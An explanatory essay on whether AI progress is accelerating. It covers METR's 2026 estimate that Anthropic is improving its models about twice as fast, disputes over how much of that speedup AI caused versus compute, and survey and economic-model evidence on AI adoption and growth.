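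Loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the ECI rose by 27 points. Then loss fell sharply in 2026 while the ECI stayed close to its existing trend. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use a long output, which affects test scores but not loss. "Seven times faster" describes progress in predicting OpenAI's code, and nobody yet knows how to convert it into a rate of capability growth.

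### Three curves that look alike

An acceleration can be a one-time jump, a shift to a faster but steady rate, or the start of progress that keeps getting faster. The third is very hard to recognize early.

Suppose a capability score has been rising by one point a month and has reached 100. It might then jump by four points and return to its old rate, or it might rise by two points a month from then on. Or it might follow the runaway curve $100 + 1.5t/(1 - t/24)$, where $t$ is the number of months since it reached 100, and go to infinity after two years.

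| Month | Old trend | One-off step | New steady rate | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 106 | 104 | 103 |
| 4 | 104 | 108 | 108 | 107 |
| 6 | 106 | 110 | 112 | 112 |
| 12 | 112 | 116 | 124 | 136 |
| 18 | 118 | 122 | 136 | 208 |

If a company releases models in months 2, 4 and 6 that score 104, 108 and 111, all three of the new curves fit those scores to within 2 points. That is less than the uncertainty in a recent ECI score, which is about 3 points either way. By month 12 the curves are at least 8 points apart, so one good measurement would probably distinguish them.

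A step can also take a long time. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, describes a case in which horizons double every 3.5 months for two years as companies scale up reinforcement learning. Horizons then return to doubling every 7 months. They would end up about ten times as long as without the speedup, but while the speedup lasted, it would look like a new steady rate.

Slowdowns are just as hard to predict. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicted a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential curve predicts ever larger gains. METR objects that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can change the predicted ceiling enormously. The highest ECI score rose by another 6 points between the paper's publication in February 2026 and June.

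Even the date of a break is uncertain. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI's judgment about experiments with that of human experts, tested a break at every model release that left at least three models on each side, and chose the date at which two trend lines improved the fit most over a single line. One of its measures doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months afterward. The interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is treated as known, and 1.7 to 5.0 months if it is estimated. An interval computed after picking the break by eye will therefore be too narrow.

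Extra compute is an obvious cause of steps in a trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above trend on the company's internal index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. A company can't keep increasing the size of its training runs unusually fast, so an acceleration caused by larger runs would end on its own.

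### Delays between research and release

A new model is the result of research done months earlier, because developers have to test the ideas, combine them and train the model before anyone outside can measure it. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, reports outside estimates that the largest training runs alone take three to four months. If research doubled in speed today and the whole delay were six months, public scores would not reflect the change for half a year. In the example above, it could then take another six months or more to tell what kind of acceleration it was.

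AI's own contribution takes even longer to appear in capability trends, because researchers must first use a new model to speed up their work, and that work must then feed into a later model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expects this delay to be fairly long, and so is wary of crediting a model with a change in trend that begins when the model is released.

Delays can also bunch progress together. gw argues that this explains the break in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Cotra and Denain's line bends close to that date. On this account, progress stalled before 2026 and has been catching up since, and the same total fall in loss would show no bend if it were spread evenly over the whole period.

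gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation to beat, which seems fair given how little loss moved before GPT-5.3. The weak point is that loss kept falling after Spud, which gw puts down to further increases in scale. A backlog has to run out eventually. If loss is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, catching up will be a much less convincing explanation.

### How well have trend forecasts done?

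*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

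Trend extrapolation was more accurate than most of these forecasts but still underestimated progress. In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power spent while a model answers, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. So far, all four have. But Todd also extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, and those numbers were too low.

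Cotra's forecast failed sooner. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, in case the recent, faster trend was real. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra was guessing that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The trend since 2024 would have predicted Opus 4.6's time horizon better than the trend since 2019. The estimated horizon was 12 hours; the trend since 2024, with its 89-day doubling time, implied 9.4 hours at the release date, and the trend since 2019 implied 6.9. METR published the 89-day figure a week before the release, so this is a genuine forecast, but it is a weak test because the estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both predictions.

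So far, the forecasters who gave recent data the most weight have done best. But Todd's scores all cover the same 18 months, and one surprise, how quickly reasoning models kept improving, could have caused most of the errors. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no sign of this by June 2026, but if it happens, forecasters who extrapolated from 2024 will be the furthest off.

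## How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

The public ECI showed no second acceleration by June 2026, but companies also use models they haven't released. In the late summer and autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to assess whether its models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. METR published its assessment on November 5.

### What METR could see

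According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

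The access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate, but they can't check most of METR's reasoning about causes.

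### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

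The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to fit. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic's score now rises by 19 points a year. If it used to rise by 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if the true earlier rate was 13.6, progress is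 only 1.4 times as fast.

Newer, unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off step and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue this. The unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that progress on messier work may not have accelerated in the same way. Deciding which experiment to run next is one example of such work.

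### The 80% estimate

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that much of the early speedup, in late 2025, probably had causes besides AI, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

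The 1.9 is an average over the 12 months from October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that period, so the 80% shouldn't be applied to the whole year's progress. In April, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the labor uplift was 1.55, which would have made AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Unless his guess was far too low, something other than AI must have caused much of the acceleration in the first half of those 12 months.

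The interviews don't settle how much of the acceleration AI caused. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations isn't public.

AI was mostly helping people do research, however much of the acceleration it caused. METR understood that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

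### Why a doubling matters

A doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. The version that took effect in July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
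2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

That reading is reasonable, but the policy's first condition is stricter than METR's comparison. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% above its average for that period, a current pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the policy's baseline.

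Anthropic had been close to the twofold threshold for months. The public version of its August 2026 risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two," and said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

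METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between risk and acceleration had also come up in METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report (2026), where METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

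### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra works backward from METR's result and estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers perhaps tenfold. Each step of this estimate depends on an assumption.

The first assumption is that progress has doubled and that AI is the cause. The second is that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. Suppose capability used to rise by 9 points a year, 6 from algorithms and 3 from training compute. Doubling that to 18 while compute still supplies 3 requires 15 from algorithms, which is 2.5 times their old rate. If algorithms used to supply only half of the progress, they would need to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

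The third assumption is that the speed of algorithmic progress is a Cobb-Douglas function of research labor and experiment compute, with equal weight on each. If AI doesn't change how much experiment compute researchers have, the required labor uplift is the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up a faster pace takes more effort each month. Suppose steady progress normally requires 40% more research effort each year. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast for six months, researchers get through 15 months' worth of ideas, nine months more than usual. To keep up that pace, they then need $1.4^{0.75} \approx 1.29$ times as much effort, on top of the usual growth. Under the square rule, this multiplies the required labor uplift by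 1.66, from 6.25 to about 10. If effort normally had to double each year, the required uplift would be about 18.

Cotra says her estimate of about 10 is very uncertain. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less than a tenfold uplift, because a team's output grows more slowly than its size.

The calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. The table uses the square rule, leaves out the last step, and assumes that algorithms previously accounted for two-thirds of progress.

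| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x | 2.1 |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.6 |
| 1.9x | 2.35x | 5.5 |
| 2x | 2.5x | 6.3 |
| 3x | 4x | 16 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress therefore becomes 2 to 16 for labor uplift. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the required uplift is 2.6, about the same as Thomas Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's second-quarter code output. Subtracting other causes also lowers the required uplift substantially. If progress has doubled but would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and the other causes also worked through better algorithms, AI had to speed up algorithmic progress only 1.9-fold, which takes an uplift of 3.7.

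Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has the usual weaknesses of self-reported speedups.

The code count offers some support. If every line is as good as before, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for the third quarter. A large uplift by October is believable, but ten is near the upper end of what this evidence supports.

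Cotra also considers a scenario in which the acceleration compounds, with each generation of models speeding up research more than the last. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether this extrapolation holds depends on how the speedup was achieved, especially whether researchers also got more compute.

### Faster researchers need more compute

Cotra's third step keeps experiment compute on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become much more productive would raise compute above that path, because they have more ideas ready to test and each additional chip is worth more than before.

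Tadepalli uses the formula $L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$ from Redwood Research for the speed of algorithmic progress. With labor $L$ and experiment compute $E$, a little more compute raises that speed in proportion to

$$0.45\left(\frac{L}{E}\right)^{0.55}.$$

The benefit of another chip depends only on the ratio of labor $L$ to compute $E$. If AI doubles $L$, each extra chip becomes about 1.46 times as valuable. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until $E$ has also doubled and the ratio is back to its old level.

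The increase in labor needed for a given speedup depends on whether compute grows too. Doubling algorithmic progress with compute fixed requires labor to rise by a factor of $2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$. If compute grows in proportion to labor, doubling both is enough.

It also changes AI's share of the acceleration. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute as well multiplies that by 1.37, making progress twice as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% combines the two, AI accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration, compute for 36%, and other causes for 20%.

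METR's finding on training compute doesn't answer this objection, because training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips. METR also reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli replies that this may be true because Anthropic can assign more compute to experiments. One researcher METR interviewed said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute."

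The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that more compute costs the same per chip. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and both become more expensive the more it needs. If a $K$-fold rise in labor leads the company to increase compute by a factor of $K^e$, then AI's share of their joint effect is

$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45e}.$$

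AI's share of the acceleration is 55% when $e = 1$ and 100% when $e = 0$. It reaches 80% when $e$ is about 0.3, meaning that doubling labor leads to only about 23% more compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, for $e$ to be this low, either the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by such slow adjustment, since AI companies are constantly concerned with deciding who gets compute.

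The 80% could also be right if the exponent on labor were much larger, but Epoch AI's cost estimates suggest that it is less than 0.55. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company gets the most from its budget by dividing it between inputs in proportion to their exponents, and Epoch AI estimates that staff costs are lower than the cost of research compute.

Tadepalli's reasoning about Anthropic's incentives is sound, but there is little public evidence of what the company actually did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes spending on serving customers, and it doesn't show growth speeding up. Tadepalli's objection requires *experiment* compute to have grown faster than before, because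 compute that keeps growing at its old rate can't explain why progress sped up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute. A record of those allocations going back to 2024 would be enough to test the objection, but a single snapshot would not.

### Direct and total effects

Tadepalli suggests a charitable reading of METR's 80%, in which METR credited AI with the results of compute that Anthropic added because of AI. On that reading, METR and Tadepalli could agree on everything that happened and still attribute different shares of the acceleration to AI.

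The *direct effect* of AI is the change in research speed when experiment compute stays where it would have been without AI. The *total effect* also includes the speedup from the extra compute that AI leads the company to use. In the example where AI doubles labor and the company doubles compute in response, the direct effect is a 1.46-fold speedup and the total effect is twofold. To explain why progress sped up, we should use the total effect, since without AI the company would have had no reason to add the compute. The direct effect is useful for estimating what AI could do with a fixed number of chips.

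The two diverge as AI gets better:

| Labor uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress, compute fixed | Compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5x | 2x |
| 3.5 | 2x | 3.5x |
| 10 | 3.5x | 10x |
| 100 | 13x | 100x |

If experiment compute can keep growing in step with AI labor, the total effect is the better guide to how fast progress will be. But the feedback loop then depends on chips, factories and revenue as well as software, so it can't go faster than they do. A tenfold labor uplift would require ten times the experiment compute, on top of the growth already expected. Anthropic's total spending, which grows fourfold a year, takes about 20 months to rise tenfold, and that growth is already part of the trend.

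A company can make faster progress for a while by moving chips from other uses to experiments, but this is a one-time gain, and some of those uses take up few chips. OpenAI reportedly used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, so giving up all final training runs would have increased its experiment compute by only a ninth. Taking chips away from serving customers would free many more but would reduce revenue.

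When compute can't keep up, because chips are scarce or a regulator has capped their use, only the direct effect remains. The direct effect is also what matters for self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition happens without growth in compute. This is why Tadepalli thinks the objection strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute. In the twofold example, a company that had to keep experiment compute on its old path would lose more than half of the increase in speed.

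The distinction also affects Cotra's inference. If algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast while compute rose fully in step, a 2.5-fold labor uplift was enough to explain the speedup, ignoring any effect of ideas getting harder to find. The same observed doubling in the pace of AI progress then implies that today's AI is less helpful, and that progress would respond less to further improvements in AI if compute stops growing.

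The second condition in Anthropic's policy separates AI's contribution from "acceleration in compute," but compute added because of AI counts as both. AI caused most of the doubling if we count its total effect, including that compute, but it may have caused less than half if we count only its direct effect.

### Automation and explosion

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who developed the 2023 takeoff model, treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

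AI is already better at research than Davidson had realized, and it is improving faster, which suggests that automation will come earlier. We can draw this conclusion without knowing exactly how much of the acceleration AI caused, but only if the gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research.

To judge whether progress would accelerate after that, Davidson goes through the feedback loop with compute held fixed. Each link needs its own evidence.

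Davidson now thinks effective research labor responds much more strongly to AI capability than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in the ECI came with a large rise in that labor. If the true uplift was 2.5 instead of 10, this update should be smaller.

The evidence only slightly changes estimates of how much extra labor increases total research effort. Davidson argues that more labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though a bottleneck could still appear later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, so progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which counts somewhat against such a slowdown.

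Davidson's argument here depends on the assumption that labor accelerated and compute growth did not, which Tadepalli disputed two weeks later. If experiment compute rose in step with labor, the doubling doesn't rule out even a severe bottleneck, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort even in the Leontief function, where extra labor is useless without extra compute. METR's evidence can distinguish a weak bottleneck from a strong one only with information about experiment compute that isn't yet public.

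Davidson makes a small upward update on the link from research effort to capability, because some of the recent speedup came from progress being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from greater effort. Davidson adds that a smaller update on one link calls for a larger one on another. People who doubt that AI supplied much labor still have to explain the faster progress, so they should conclude that each unit of research effort was more productive than they had thought. Extra experiment compute could also explain the faster progress, without strengthening any link of a loop that runs at fixed compute.

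Overall, Davidson thinks the evidence favors acceleration but is far from overwhelming, and that it "still could go either way." Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how easily labor and compute can substitute for each other, which economists have tried to estimate directly. Even if progress never accelerates by itself, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, and thinks that alone would be more than society can handle.

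## What can adoption data say about takeoff?

AI may have doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic, but most other companies report that it hasn't changed their productivity or headcount. Takeoff could still be fast even if the economy absorbs new technology slowly, because the core feedback loop runs through AI companies and could speed up before the rest of the economy changes much.

### How many businesses use AI?

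Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

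The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Those expectations were, if anything, slightly too low, since Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 24.6% for the two weeks ending October 4.

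Joining the old and new series would make a change of wording look like a burst of growth. A second break may soon follow. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that since October 19, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this used to be called AI. A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write emails might hesitate to say that the business uses "Super Intelligence."

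Survey estimates of AI adoption from the same months can differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI at work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

Part of the gap comes from counting firms instead of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If 40% of these firms and 20% of smaller ones use AI, only about 20% of firms use it, but 31% of workers are at a firm that does. Allen thinks differences like this explain a considerable share of the gap, though they probably don't explain most of it. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment,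 the figure rises only to 32%. For the rest, Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI.

These figures all count someone who used AI once the same as someone who uses it all day. In the survey of individuals, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week. Gallup found that 8% of US workers used AI daily in mid-2025 and 16% in the third quarter of 2026. Firms' use is also narrow. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

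### Few visible effects so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

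The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.25%. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so at least one group is wrong about the direction.

Census survey answers about AI's effect on jobs changed little over two years. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. This correlation may not be causal, since a firm already trying to cut costs might both buy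 AI and lay people off.

Executives have no record of how their firm would have done without AI, so these answers have the same weakness as programmers' guesses about their own speedup. Wage and employment records don't depend on guesses, but they haven't settled the question either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects in economy-wide labor data as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI as mixed.

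### From task savings to growth forecasts

Economists often turn numbers like these into a growth forecast using *Hulten's theorem*, a 1978 result about how savings on individual tasks add up. If a task accounts for 2% of all spending in the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about 2% × 10% = 0.2%. The total gain is the sum of these gains across all affected tasks. Productivity here means *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output from a given amount of labor and capital.

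Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast is the best-known use of the theorem for AI. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists its inputs:

1. AI could help with 20% of US tasks.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks.
3. AI cuts labor costs on these tasks by 27%, and 4.6% × 27% = 1.24%.

Labor is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu's published estimate of the TFP gain, at most 0.71% over ten years (about 0.07% a year), implies that labor makes up about 57% of the cost. Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the measured savings come from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Correcting for harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

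The formula is simple, so all the disagreement is about its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because it holds each task's share of spending fixed, and a large fall in a task's cost changes that share. Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 10% of spending. The table shows how much productivity then rises in a CES economy for different values of $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The middle column shows the prediction from Hulten's formula, with changes measured in logarithms.

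| Cost of the affected tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Hulten's formula) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Halved | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 times lower | 21% | 58% | 990% |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, hardly matters for a 10% saving but matters more than anything else for a hundredfold one. If tasks are poor substitutes, people soon have all they want of the cheap ones, and nearly all spending goes to the tasks AI hasn't reached, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. The gains keep growing if tasks are good substitutes, because people shift toward the cheap ones.

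A more serious limitation for takeoff is that the formula takes AI's capabilities as given. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 assessment of what language models could help with. If better models doubled both that figure and the share of tasks on which AI is profitable, the ten-year gain would be 2.8% instead of 0.71%, even with the same saving per task. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who adapted the method for Europe forecast only five years ahead because the method doesn't capture longer-term transformation. Acemoglu's calculation is a reasonable estimate of what 2023's technology might add to the economy, but it isn't evidence that AI will stay at its 2023 level.

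### Three futures from one starting point

Korinek and colleagues let the inputs change. Their working paper, from The Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. The first-order formula is again Hulten's:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s \times m \times d \times a,$$

where $s$ is labor's share of income (0.6), $m$ is the share of tasks AI affects, $d$ is the fraction of that work actually done with AI, and $a$ is the productivity gain on it, in logarithms. In the middle scenario, this gives $0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 3.2\%$. The exact answer is 2.9%.

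| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects ($m$) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI ($d$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI ($m \times d$) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

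GDP rises by more than TFP because TFP is only one part of growth and firms also invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, the labor share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and the wages of office and professional workers are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI.

All three scenarios have the same $m$ and $d$ in mid-2026, and they diverge almost entirely after 2027. With those values and a starting $a$ of 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives AI's total contribution to TFP so far as 0.25% to 0.4%. Few executives could detect an effect that small among everything else that moves a firm's sales. A survey in which nine in ten report no effect is therefore about what we should expect now in every scenario, including the one where growth reaches 15% within four years. Korinek and colleagues make much the same point about labor data, where the muted effects could mean that AI's impact will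 stay modest or that something extreme has only just begun.

We can't use the scenarios to judge which is more likely, because Korinek and colleagues choose the path of AI's capabilities in advance. Any speedup from AI improving AI is already included in their inputs. In their model, AI can speed up research in general, but the new ideas don't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, though they call their estimates of this effect a likely lower bound. Once someone has predicted a takeoff by other means, the paper is useful for working out how it would affect wages and jobs.

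### The case that slow diffusion means slow takeoff

The record of past technologies is good reason to expect a long wait for large economic effects. According to Cunningham's summaries, electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity noticeably, and economists at Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms tended to begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology.

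The usual explanation is complementary investment. A factory owner who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from rebuilding the factory so that every machine had its own motor and could stand wherever it was most useful. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims may likewise have to reorganize its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Regulation adds to the delay. The IMF economists calculated that if rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy halved AI's reach in the areas they cover, Europe's productivity gains would fall by more than 30%.

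The evidence so far is about adoption, not how fast capabilities rise, but the two can be connected. AI companies have to reorganize research around AI, just as an insurer has to reorganize claims, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Low adoption might also show that AI is less capable than its test scores suggest, since it's hard to see why so many firms would use it for so little if it could do most office work cheaply and reliably. If customers are slow to buy AI, AI companies will also have less money for the chips that research needs.

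The argument about capability is worth taking seriously, because benchmarks favor tidy tasks with checkable answers, while much office work is messy and hard to check. But low adoption shows how useful AI is across the whole economy, and AI research is a small and unusual part of that economy.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research.

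Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.3% directly, because old ideas help people find new ones, and by another 0.8% through better narrow capabilities. The total, 1.1%, is more than 1%, so the rate of discovery grows faster than the stock of algorithms and progress speeds up by itself. Broad capabilities don't contribute to this total, so an AI that was excellent at making training runs more efficient would produce the same acceleration even if it was useless to an insurer.

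Growth in broad capabilities could even slow in the meantime. If every 1% improvement in algorithms weakened the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the total for broad capabilities would be 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. This is below the threshold of 1, so their growth would slow while algorithmic progress accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if practical work requires data that AI companies don't have. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, so AI might surpass researchers at improving algorithms well before it surpasses people at most other jobs.

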